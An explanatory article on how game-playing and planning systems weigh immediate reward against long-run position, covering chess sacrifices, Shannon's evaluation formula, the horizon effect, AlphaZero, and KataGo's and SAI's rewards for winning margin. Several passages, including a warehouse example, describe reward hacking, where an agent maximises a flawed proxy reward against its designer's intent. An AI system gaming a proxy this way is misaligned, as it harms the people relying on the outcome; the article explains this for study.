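# Trading short-term reward against long-run strategic position in learned planning systems

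## The choice between a gain now and a better position later

In chess, a sacrifice is a move that gives up a piece in return for some other kind of advantage. Players call the pieces on the board material and conventionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9. In a 1994 game, the world champion, Garry Kasparov, gave up a rook for one of Alexei Shirov's bishops on move 17, which put him two points behind. In return he gained control of the white squares, which Shirov could no longer defend properly and Kasparov's own bishop soon dominated. Many of the grandmasters watching doubted that this was enough. Shirov gave the material back on move 28, and Kasparov won on move 38.

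Some sacrifices are much less risky than others. The chess master Rudolf Spielmann separated sham sacrifices, where the player soon wins the material back or forces checkmate, from real ones, where the player has to carry on with less material for quite some time. A player who sees far enough ahead can calculate that a sham sacrifice works. The outcome of a real sacrifice is too far off to calculate, so at some point the player has to judge how good the position is.

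Computer systems that learn to plan, such as chess engines and language-model agents, often have to choose between taking a gain they can count right away and accepting less now to reach a position from which they can gain more later. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts over many steps, for instance to play a long strategy game.

### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning studies such systems, which learn by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical signal called the *reward*. The system that makes the choices is the *agent*. At each step it is in some *position*, which here means its current situation (usually called the *state*) viewed in terms of what the agent can still achieve from it. The agent takes an *action*, such as a chess move, and its surroundings determine its next position and reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over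 a whole episode, such as one game. The agent's *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that it uses to pick an action in each position.

A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect from a position onwards if it follows a given policy. The return depends on the policy, so a beginner might well have lost from the position in which Kasparov's bishop was worth a rook. *Planning* means working out what possible actions would lead to before taking any of them. This requires a model of how the environment responds, and for a chess program the rules of the game provide most of that model.

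With these terms the choice between now and later comes down to one rule: choose the action with the largest reward now plus value of the next position. In symbols, an agent in position *s* should pick the action *a* that maximises

r(s, a) + V(s′)

where *r* is the reward for the action, *s′* is the position that follows and *V* is the value function. Where several positions might follow, the agent averages over them according to their probabilities.

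The rule looks only one step ahead, but it accounts for the long run because *V* already includes the rewards expected after the next position. If *V* is the correct value under the best possible policy, the step the rule picks is also the best step for the whole episode. The hard part is finding *V*, because the agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values and keep correcting the estimates as it gains experience. A position can give almost no reward itself and still have a high value, because it regularly leads to positions that give large rewards.

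Suppose a chess agent gets a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Capturing a rook and giving one away then both earn a reward of 0, and either move helps the agent only if it raises the value of the position. Capturing material is an immediate gain only if the designer adds a reward for it.

### Ten turns, two options

Suppose a task lasts ten turns and offers two options at the start. Option A gives 1 point every turn. Option B gives nothing for the first three turns and 2 points a turn after that. Option A is ahead through turn 5, the two are tied at 6 points after turn 6, and option B finishes with 14 points to option A's 10.

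| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

A leads for the first five turns, the two tie at turn 6, and B ends ahead by 14 to 10. The rule correctly selects B from the first turn, because A brings 1 point now and a position worth 9 more, while B brings nothing now but a position worth 14.

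A planner that adds up only five turns finds 5 points for A against 4 for B, and picks A. One that adds up seven turns finds 7 against 8, and picks B. Nothing about the options has changed between the two cases. (These sums count a point at turn 10 as fully equal to a point at turn 1. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor, and a heavy enough discount turns the choice back to A.)

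B's three unpaid turns are worth nothing by themselves. An agent that completes them and then switches to A collects 7 points in the remaining turns, fewer than if it had followed either option to the end. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025) study this kind of dependence in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. They call the early, costly step the *set-up decision* and the later, profitable step the *pay-off decision*. In their main example, an agent in a maze can follow a long, winding path to its target or take a slight detour to pick up a key that opens a shortcut. If someone blocks the shortcut, the best plan no longer includes the key, because the detour was useful only for opening the shortcut.

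They also give an example small enough to check by hand. An agent has two steps and can either stay where it is or move to a second position. Staying gives a reward of 1. Moving gives only 0.5, but in the new position one action gives 2.5 and another gives 1. Moving and then taking the higher-reward action gives 3 in total, while staying twice gives 2. Without that action, moving gives a total of only 1.5, so the agent should stay.

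Suppose the action that gave a reward of 0.5 or 2.5, depending on the position, instead gives 1.5 in both positions, while the alternative still gives 1. The best plan still consists of the same two actions and has the same total reward of 3. But the move is now worth making even without the follow-up, because the total would be 2.5, compared with 2 for staying put.

The agent behaves identically under both sets of rewards, but it gives something up for later in only one of the cases. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez measure the difference by how far the probability of the set-up decision falls when the pay-off decision is no longer available. It falls from 1 to 0 under the first set of rewards and does not fall under the second. A move that looks patient is therefore weak evidence of patience, because explaining it requires knowing what the agent would have done without the reward at the end.

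### Three ways to choose badly

If an agent picks A when its designers would have preferred B, it may not have looked far enough ahead, like the planner that added up five turns. Counting more turns would fix that, and so would a good value function at the point where the planner stops counting. After five turns, A still has 5 points to come and B has 10. A planner that adds those to its five-turn totals gets 10 for A and 14 for B, so it picks B without calculating any further ahead. A chess player does roughly the same when making a real sacrifice.

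Alternatively, the agent may have considered all ten turns but misjudged the later position. If it expects B to yield 1.4 points a turn after the wait, when the true figure is 2, it forecasts 9.8 points and takes A. It would need an estimate above 10/7, or about 1.43, to prefer B. Overestimating B can also lead to the wrong choice. If the agent expects 2 points a turn after the wait but B yields only 1, it gives up 10 points to get 7. Many chess sacrifices likewise give up a piece without gaining enough in return.

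The remaining possibility is that the reward measures the wrong thing. Suppose the points count the parcels a warehouse sends out, but the owner cares about parcels that arrive intact. Option B is now a faster packing line that takes three turns to install and breaks half of what it packs. It sends out 14 parcels, of which 7 arrive intact. Option A sends out 10 and breaks none. An agent that looks all ten turns ahead and forecasts the points perfectly will choose B, so the owner gets 7 intact parcels instead of 10. The planner that adds up only five turns chooses A, which happens to be better for the owner.

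The remedies for the other two cases make this last one worse. A longer planning horizon and better estimates help an agent get more of whatever its reward measures, which is what the designer wants only if the reward is sound. With a flawed reward, a better planner does damage more reliably. It can also be hard to tell the faults apart from an agent's behavior, since an agent that takes points early may be short-sighted or may be planning far ahead under a reward that favors points.

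### Why designers reward what they can count

Anyone can count the material on a chessboard in a few seconds and get the same answer, and later moves can't make that count wrong. The value of a position is harder to check because it depends on moves that nobody has played yet. Checking it requires playing the position out more than once, because luck and mistakes affect any single game. For example, Kasparov's win over Shirov doesn't show whether his sacrifice was worth a rook. Shirov missed a better 28th move, after which Kasparov could have forced a draw but would have had no clear advantage.

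Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) did this checking on a large scale in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*. They took 541 positions from chess games and had the engine Stockfish, with some randomness in its play, finish each one 20 times, which required more than 10,000 playouts. The results hold only for this version of Stockfish, and it is uncertain how consistently it plays. They then compared positions in pairs, keeping only pairs whose average results differed by more than twice the statistical error. In 16% of these pairs, the position with the better material balance had the worse average result, a mismatch that Liu and colleagues call a scoreboard trap.

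The material count is attractive because it is trivial to compute, is available on every move, and in this test was right about five times out of six. The result of a game comes only at the end, perhaps after hundreds of turns, and the agent then has to learn from that single number which of its many actions helped. A designer who wants faster training will therefore be tempted to reward the agent for gaining material.

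The *score* is the running number visible during a task, such as material in chess or points in a strategy game. The *outcome* is the final result the designer cares about, such as a win. A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer wants. Score and outcome can come from the same formula. Liu and colleagues work mainly with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building civilizations that computes each player's score from things such as citizens, technologies and culture. Their games last 120 turns and they train for the score at the end, so the number that is only a score at turn 50 is the outcome at turn 120. They named their training method after the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can have a treat now or wait for a better one. The method rewards a position for what it leads to many turns later, even if getting there means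 giving up score now.

Whether rewarding an agent for score gains does harm depends on the task. Suppose a designer gives a Freeciv agent a reward each turn equal to the increase in its score. Over a full game, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so an agent that plans to the end has the right incentive, and only a short-sighted one will go wrong. If a chess agent is rewarded in the same way for material, the rewards add up to its material balance when the game stops. But a player can be well ahead in material and still be checkmated, so even a perfectly far-sighted agent has the wrong incentive and may learn to win pieces even when this loses the game. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that the designer would not want.

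In chess, rewarding only the win seems an easy remedy. It works because the rules define a win exactly, so the measured result is the wanted one. Few tasks outside games are like that. If the warehouse owner withheld all reward until turn 10 and then based it on the total number of parcels sent, the agent would still install the line that breaks half of them, because broken parcels count toward the total.

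## How game programs put a value on a position

A chess program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) calculated that this would take far too long. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives around 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million of these lines every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and estimating how good each resulting position is. Chess programs have done some version of this ever since, but they now make the estimate very differently.

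### A few moves of search, then a formula

Shannon's estimate is a sum, measured in pawns:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are weak pawns (doubled, backward and isolated), and M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king gets 200 points so that losing it outweighs everything else.

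Shannon's formula gives position a value, with ten extra legal moves worth one pawn. A player who gives up a rook for a bishop, as Kasparov did against Shirov, would need 20 extra legal moves to make up the two-pawn difference. But the weights for mobility and weak pawns were Shannon's rough guesses, and he offered the whole formula only as an illustration. He wanted the full version to cover advantages that last longer than the lines the program can calculate, such as control of the centre or pressure near the enemy king.

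To choose a move, the program lists its own moves and the opponent's replies, and applies the formula to each resulting position. It assumes the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest value for the program, so it plays the move whose worst case has the highest value. In Shannon's example, White has three moves whose worst cases are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. A deeper search repeats these steps over more moves. The program is still choosing the largest reward plus value, but chess gives no reward before the end of the game, so the choice depends entirely on the values of the positions where the search stops.

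Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a million evaluations per second. Later programs avoided much of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which stops searching a line of play as soon as another option is provably at least as good.

Such a program will play a sham sacrifice, even of its queen, if its search reaches the checkmate or the recovery of the material. For a real sacrifice, the search finds only the loss, so the program will play the move only if the positional terms in its formula outweigh the missing piece.

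### Losses beyond the horizon

A formula that counts material also goes wrong if the program applies it in the middle of an exchange. When queens are being traded, one side is a queen ahead until the other recaptures. Shannon proposed evaluating only quiet positions, and this became *quiescence search*. When the program reaches its normal depth, it keeps following captures, and sometimes other forcing moves, until there are none left that matter, and then it applies the formula.

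A subtler fault remains, which Berliner (1973) called the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. A loss that comes after the last move searched does not affect the position's value. The program can therefore play moves that only delay an unavoidable loss until it falls outside the search, even if those moves make its position worse.

Friedel (2020) describes one of Berliner's examples in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by advancing a pawn to c4. A human player immediately sees that the bishop is lost. The program looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is a move by one side).

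The program first tries 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4. After these three half-moves, a plain material count puts White a pawn ahead. Quiescence search corrects this because it continues through captures, and Black's next move captures the bishop. White has then lost 3 points and gained 1.

Then the program tries pushing a pawn that has nothing to do with the bishop, with 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3. After this line's three half-moves, also the length of the other line, the bishop is still on the board and Black has no capture that wins anything. Black's strong move is the pawn advance to c4, which quiescence search leaves out because it isn't a capture. The program therefore counts a loss of 1 point, better than the loss of 2 in the other line, and plays the pawn push. Black then traps the bishop anyway, and White ends up 3 points down instead of 2.

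After 1.e5 dxe5 the bishop is still under attack, and the program can lose even more material by trying to delay its capture. In Friedel's account, the program next gives up a rook for a less valuable piece, which again pushes the bishop's capture beyond its search depth.

Searching deeper moves the horizon further away, and some programs also search further along lines that contain a check, a remedy listed on the Chessprogramming wiki. Neither removes the problem, because the search still has to stop somewhere. In his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Berliner argued that a program should evaluate a position only after every quantity in its formula has settled, not just the material. His own program regularly searched ten half-moves deep on tactical problems, when the best programs of the day managed about five, but it didn't play complete games well.

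People learned to take advantage of this. In 1983 Friedel tested a popular chess computer in a position where it was winning easily but was about to lose a trapped knight. If White took the knight at once, the computer won with its pawns, so White moved the king away instead. The computer then gave away two pawns, one after the other, to delay losing the knight, which left White with a draw.

Programs that calculated well but judged positions by a fixed formula also handled slow advantages poorly. A human could block the position with pawns, leaving little to calculate, and then improve it gradually. Kasparov beat the program X3D Fritz this way in 2003, building up on one side of the board while the program moved its pieces back and forth.

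The formulas could also be wrong about a whole type of position. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), by Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik recalls that engines of the 1990s rated White about a pawn ahead in an endgame that arises from the Berlin Defence. Kramnik thought Black's difficulties were smaller, and he used the opening successfully in his 2000 title match against Kasparov. Modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal. The match was between two humans, so it is better evidence of the engines' judgment than of how to beat them.

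### Learning the value from finished games

Shannon thought the main weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a second program that would adjust the weights based on the results of games, but saw no practical way to do it. Later programmers found ways, and some programs even learned the values of the pieces from scratch by playing against themselves. But in most of them, people still chose at least some of the features used to evaluate a position, and the search was still the traditional one.

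DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, used no hand-chosen chess features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that starts from random play, given only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position *s* and computes both a value function and a policy. The value function gives *v*, the expected outcome of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which is a first guess at how promising the move is.

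One cycle of training begins with a game that the program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions already examined until it comes to a new one. At every step it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

*Q* is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, *P* is the network's initial estimate for the move, *N(s, a)* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *N(s)* is the total for all moves in the position. The constant *c* sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search starts with moves that seem promising and later relies more on the values found by simulation. AlphaZero inherited this rule from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before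 it.

In a position with two moves, suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 0.8 and a quiet move 0.2. After 100 simulations, 75 have followed the capture, with an average value of 0.10, and 25 have followed the quiet move, with an average of 0.20. With *c* = 1, the capture scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 10/76, or about 0.21. The quiet move scores 0.20 + 0.2 × 10/26, or about 0.28, so the next simulation follows the quiet move. If its average stays near 0.20, the quiet move will eventually have more visits than the capture, even though the network gave it only a quarter of the capture's probability.

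When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages for all the moves that led there, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other. During training, the program picks a move at random after 800 simulations, in proportion to the number of visits each move received, so that it has more varied games to learn from. In matches it plays the most visited move.

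At the end of the game, the rules give the outcome *z*: +1, 0 or −1. The program now trains the network on positions from many such games, adjusting it to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(s, a)

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first term pulls the predicted outcome towards the actual one. The second pulls the first guesses towards *π*, the share of visits that each move received. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, the network is learning from a stronger player than itself. The program then uses the new network for its next games, where the search starts from better guesses and produces better games again.

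The network receives the location of every piece but no piece values, such as 9 for a queen. It can learn to calculate the material balance if that helps predict the result. The average outcome is the prediction that minimizes squared error, so if positions with an extra rook lead to 90 wins, 6 draws and 4 losses in every 100 games, the best prediction for them is 0.86. If a certain kind of attack makes up for a missing rook, those positions also have a good average, and the network can learn that exception if they come up often enough.

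In a network trained on outcomes, a rook can add a lot to the value of one position and almost nothing to another. A formula with a separate material term would have to account for such differences through its other terms. The drawback is that the network's values reflect the program's own play, since *v* predicts the result if AlphaZero continues the game against itself. The size and speed of a win also don't affect *v*.

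AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to produce the games and another 64 to train the network. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at one minute per move, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, but they ran on very different hardware, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in strength came from better judgment. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero also benefited from averaging the evaluations in its search, because errors in an average tend to cancel out, whereas a traditional search passes the most extreme evaluation up the tree, including any large mistake.

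AlphaZero also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

### What the leading engines do now

AlphaZero is no longer current, but learned evaluation has replaced the hand-written kind. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, was still competing at the highest level when Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wrote *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The developers of Stockfish, the engine that Liu and colleagues used, instead added a small neural network in 2020 that is quick to update after each move. They removed the hand-written evaluation formula in 2024 but kept the fast traditional search, including quiescence search.

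In 2025 and 2026, both engines judged positions with neural networks. Stockfish still counts material, but mainly to decide when one side is so far ahead that a smaller, faster network is enough.

### Material first, then its exceptions

AlphaZero learned early in training to value material, although nobody gave it a rule for doing so. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained the program for a million steps, each an update on 4,096 positions, and saved copies of the network at intervals. For each copy, they fitted a simple model that predicted the network's evaluation, *v*, from six quantities in Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, including material, mobility and king safety. They used 100,000 positions from human games to fit the model and another 30,000 to test it. A quantity with a large weight in this model is closely associated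 with AlphaZero's evaluation.

The network learned the importance of material first, mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, in the first 3% of training. The exact timing for mobility is less clear. McGrath and colleagues write that it entered the evaluation gradually during the same period, but elsewhere in the paper they date its use, along with king safety and threats, from step 32,000 onwards.

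They also tested whether a simple model could predict chess concepts from the activity in the network's layers. By step 64,000, this model could explain more than 75% of the variation even in Stockfish 8's complete evaluation, from the tenth layer onwards. Both methods find only correlations, so they don't show whether the network uses mobility itself or something else that usually goes with it.

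Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, compared the saved copies by looking at 100 games from each of three pairings before he saw the other results. The copy from step 16,000 valued material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges to the copy from step 32,000. The step 32,000 copy underestimated the long-term sacrifices of the step 64,000 copy. The step 128,000 copy sometimes accepted such sacrifices, defended successfully and won with the extra material. AlphaZero therefore seems to have learned what pieces are worth, then when to give them up, and later which of those sacrifices don't work. This is one expert's reading of 300 games, but it fits the measurements.

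Kramnik also got the impression that AlphaZero learned short-range tactics before slower, positional play. To check this, the researchers had each pair of copies play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The copy from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 in 82.3% of the tactical games and 76.6% of the quiet ones. The next pairing showed a gap in the same direction. But quiet openings produce more draws, and the researchers call the difference marginal.

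The piece values derived from AlphaZero's games look similar to the traditional ones. Tomašev and colleagues took 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at one second per move. They fitted a model that predicted the outcome only from the difference in the number of each type of piece, then scaled the weights so that a pawn equalled 1. They repeated this for AlphaZero programs trained on altered rules, including "torpedo" chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and "pawn-sideways" chess, where pawns can also move one square to the side.

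| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual human values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, normal chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, torpedo chess | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawn-sideways chess | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating these piece values as definitive, since they come from fast games that differ from human ones in length and variety. Still, a program rewarded only for results arrived strikingly close to the values people had worked out over centuries. The altered versions of chess show why the values shouldn't be fixed in advance. When pawns are more mobile, a knight is worth about two pawns instead of three, so a program with the usual values written into it would keep making bad trades.

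Piece values are averages over many positions, so two players can agree that a knight is worth about three pawns and still disagree about whether to give up a knight in a particular game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's judgment to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to find out what AlphaZero knew about such cases that people did not, and whether people could learn it. They collected positions where two late versions of the program preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line that the search chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity in the network that consistently distinguished the chosen line. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if training on examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1%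 of the remainder because the patterns were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games.

Four leading grandmasters took part in the study, including Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the world title the following year. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

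All four players improved, from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each saw only 36 or 48 puzzles over the three stages, so the gains come to about five, three, two and one more correct answers. There was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The result is encouraging, but the players may have learned a particular concept, got used to AlphaZero's style or drawn an easier set.

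One of the failures involved the choice between material and position. The concept was to play for space (room for one's own pieces) while behind in material, without rushing to win it back. In the first round, a grandmaster playing White, a pawn down, found AlphaZero's move, an advance on the kingside, but missed some of the ideas behind it. In the final round, AlphaZero again chose to gain space, this time by advancing a pawn on the queenside. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero's calculations included the same reply, but it rated the rook as badly placed there and continued pushing the pawn.

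Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be hard and need more examples. They also think that AlphaZero generally gives less weight to material than grandmasters do, and more to space and active pieces. One player's answers are weak evidence for that. But the player and AlphaZero had both considered the rook move, and they disagreed about how good the resulting position was.

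## Rewarding the win or rewarding the margin

AlphaZero gets the same reward in training for a narrow win as for a large one. This hardly matters in chess, where a checkmate has no margin, but a game of Go ends with a score. Each player gets a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround, and White gets a fixed bonus, called *komi*, because Black moves first. The usual komi is 7.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. The player with more points wins, so a designer can reward a Go program either for winning or for its winning margin.

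In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, who explained after the game that AlphaGo chooses moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. The half point is therefore poor evidence of how close the game was.

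### Two moves, two rankings

Suppose a Go program has to choose between two moves. The safe move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. The ambitious move wins by 30 points 80% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.

With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the safe move is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and the ambitious move 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. With the margin as the reward, the safe move is worth 0.45 points and the ambitious move 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23. A program that maximises the margin therefore picks the ambitious move and loses four times as often. It would choose the safe move only if the ambitious move's losses averaged more than about 118 points.

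Go involves no luck or hidden information, so with perfect play each move leads to one definite result, and a player who always gets the most points possible also wins whenever a win is possible. Real programs can't calculate that far and have to average over what might happen, which is why they use percentages and why the two rewards conflict. Even very strong programs make mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, against a solver that plays certain positions perfectly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches.

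### Slack moves

A slack move gives up points unnecessarily. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) note in *SAI* that programs trained only to win choose such moves when they are ahead and often win by very little. Sometimes giving up points makes the win safer, as in the example above. But when a win is practically certain, every reasonable move has a winning probability close to 100%, and nothing in the program's objective favors the move that keeps more points. The program may then give up points without making the win any safer.

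That does no harm if only the win matters, but it is a nuisance for someone who wants to learn from the program how to finish a game well or to know whether a better move was available.

The same indifference does more damage when the program is behind. AlphaGo's play collapsed in its fourth game against Lee Sedol in 2016, once it no longer found a clear way to win. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily answer and that cost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. A losing player has reason to take risks, but these moves helped only if a top professional missed an obvious reply. When every move seems almost certain to lose, a program that maximizes only its chance of winning can hardly distinguish a stubborn defence from a pointless threat.

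### KataGo adds a limited reward for points

KataGo learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does, but it also tries to score well. Its developer wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, where the weaker player gets a head start. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the quantity that it maximises, its *utility*, as

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

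Here *x* is the final margin in points, positive for a win and negative for a loss, so the first term is +1 or −1. In the second term, *b* is the width of the board, which is 19 in a standard game, and *c* sets how much points matter. Wu started with *c* at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after the first two days of a 19-day training run. At the start of each search, the program sets *x₀* to the margin its network predicts.

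The arctangent rises steeply near *x₀* and flattens on both sides, so the score term stays between −*c* and +*c*. Near the centre, with a weight of 0.5 on a full-sized board, an extra point adds about 0.017 to the score term. This has the same effect as raising the winning probability by 0.8 percentage points, or by 0.7 after Wu lowered the weight.

The flattening, or saturation, prevents the program from chasing unlikely windfalls. For example, a 5% chance of gaining 100 points is worth 5 points on average, more than a certain gain of 2. But if neither affects who wins, KataGo's score term gives the gamble only 0.022, against 0.033 for the certain gain. The curve also flattens on the losing side, which keeps the program from trying very hard to avoid a large but unlikely loss of points.

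Without the centring, saturation would bring back slack moves. If the curve were always centred on zero, a program with a 60-point lead would be on the flat part, where an extra point is worth about an eleventh as much as at the centre. Moving the centre to 60 restores the full value of an extra point. The same applies to a program that is 60 points behind.

KataGo's utility can also rank the two moves from the example. If the network assigns the two moves equal probability, its expected margin is about 12 points, so *x₀* = 12.

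| Reward | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Margin in points | 0.45 | 23 |
| KataGo's utility, weight 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| KataGo's utility, weight 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The ambitious move is slightly ahead with a weight of 0.5, and the safe move is ahead with 0.4. (KataGo estimates the score term from the mean and spread of the scores its network predicts, so its figures would differ a little.) At the higher weight, the program would give up 15 percentage points of winning probability for a much bigger win, so the score term does more than break ties between equally safe moves.

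### SAI changes what counts as a win

Morandin and colleagues took a different approach with their program SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence. Its reward is still a win or a loss, but it also estimates how likely it would be to win if it had extra points or had to do without some. For a given position, the model is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

*P(x)* is the probability of winning with *x* bonus points, where a negative *x* is a penalty. The network estimates α, the expected difference in points on the board, and β, which indicates how settled the result is. Komi, *k*, is positive for White and negative for Black. The chances are even when α + k + x is zero. When β is high, a small change in *x* around that point changes the likely winner.

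Suppose a program is 6 points ahead including komi, with β = 2. Its winning probability is above 99.99%. A slack move that loses 2 points lowers this to 99.97%, a drop too small to matter in the search. If the program instead evaluates the position with a 5-point penalty, its winning probability is 88% after the good move and 12% after the slack one. In a second paper on SAI, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) compare the difficulty of telling such moves apart without a penalty to the vanishing gradient problem in neural networks, where learning stalls because changes barely affect the result. SAI avoids this by considering penalties for which the moves clearly differ.

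The network has to learn both α and β, but each game shows only who won with one komi. SAI therefore sometimes starts a new game from the middle of an old one, adjusting komi to cancel the estimated lead so that both sides have an even chance. The 2018 paper tested this on a 7×7 board, where the correct komi is known to be 9 points, and the best networks estimated about 9.

When choosing a move, SAI can average its winning probability over a range of imaginary penalties if it is ahead, or bonuses if it is behind. It sets the range from the position on the board before it starts searching. If it used positions reached during the search instead, a line of play containing a blunder would earn it a bonus that partly made up for the blunder.

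In the 2019 experiments on a 9×9 board, Morandin and colleagues varied how strongly the program pursued points. At the most extreme setting, it always acted as if the game were even and tried to win every point it could. Playing White against a much weaker network, the strong networks originally won by 7.5 points on average. Pursuing points more strongly increased this margin by up to 23.7 points, with hardly any more losses. Against equally strong opponents, the networks could also win by more, but their probability of winning fell quickly as they pursued points more strongly.

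Most of that drop in win rate disappeared when the program pursued points only while it was comfortably ahead. With a threshold of 70% winning probability, White's average margin against an equal opponent rose by up to 8.2 points from 8.9, and White still won at least 60% of the games, compared with 69.2% before. Pursuing points when the win is nearly safe therefore loses few extra games, but it still loses some against a good opponent.

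### A program trained on score alone

KataGo and SAI both keep winning as the main goal. Go programmers had long considered the score a less robust target than win or loss, which the strongest programs used. Morandin and colleagues explain why using the example of AlphaGo Zero's search, which averages the values of many positions. If those values are margins, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

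Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) tested this belief in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*. The first version of their paper describes Leela Zero Score, a variant of Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. They trained Leela Zero Score on a 9×9 board to predict the score difference instead of the winner, but still used wins to decide which new networks to keep. The rest of the training process was the same as for SAI, which they had trained earlier.

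The program learned to play sensible Go but stopped improving early. Enlarging its network after 900,000 games brought no real gain over the next 400,000. A strong amateur beat it 14 games to 1. It overreached for points when it could have taken a narrow win, and it couldn't sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning.

Pasqualini and colleagues compared Leela Zero Score with SAI by running 207 matches of 20 games each between networks from the two programs. After similar amounts of training, Leela Zero Score was about 1,500 points weaker on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. With a gap that large, the weaker player would win about one game in 5,600.

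This supports the old view, at least for this kind of program on a small board. The size of the gap is less certain, because the comparison involves one training run on score and SAI differs from an ordinary win-or-loss program in other ways, such as the extra games with adjusted komi. These differences may account for some of its advantage. But Leela Zero Score's play has the weaknesses we would expect from the averaging argument, so the reward probably explains much of the gap.

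The revised version of the paper adds a theoretical explanation. A player who wants to win should avoid uncertainty when ahead and look for it when behind. Rewarding the average margin gives the player no reason to do either. Pasqualini and colleagues argue that a program with imperfect estimates faces the same problem in Go as in a game of chance, because it can't tell exactly how an uncertain position will turn out.

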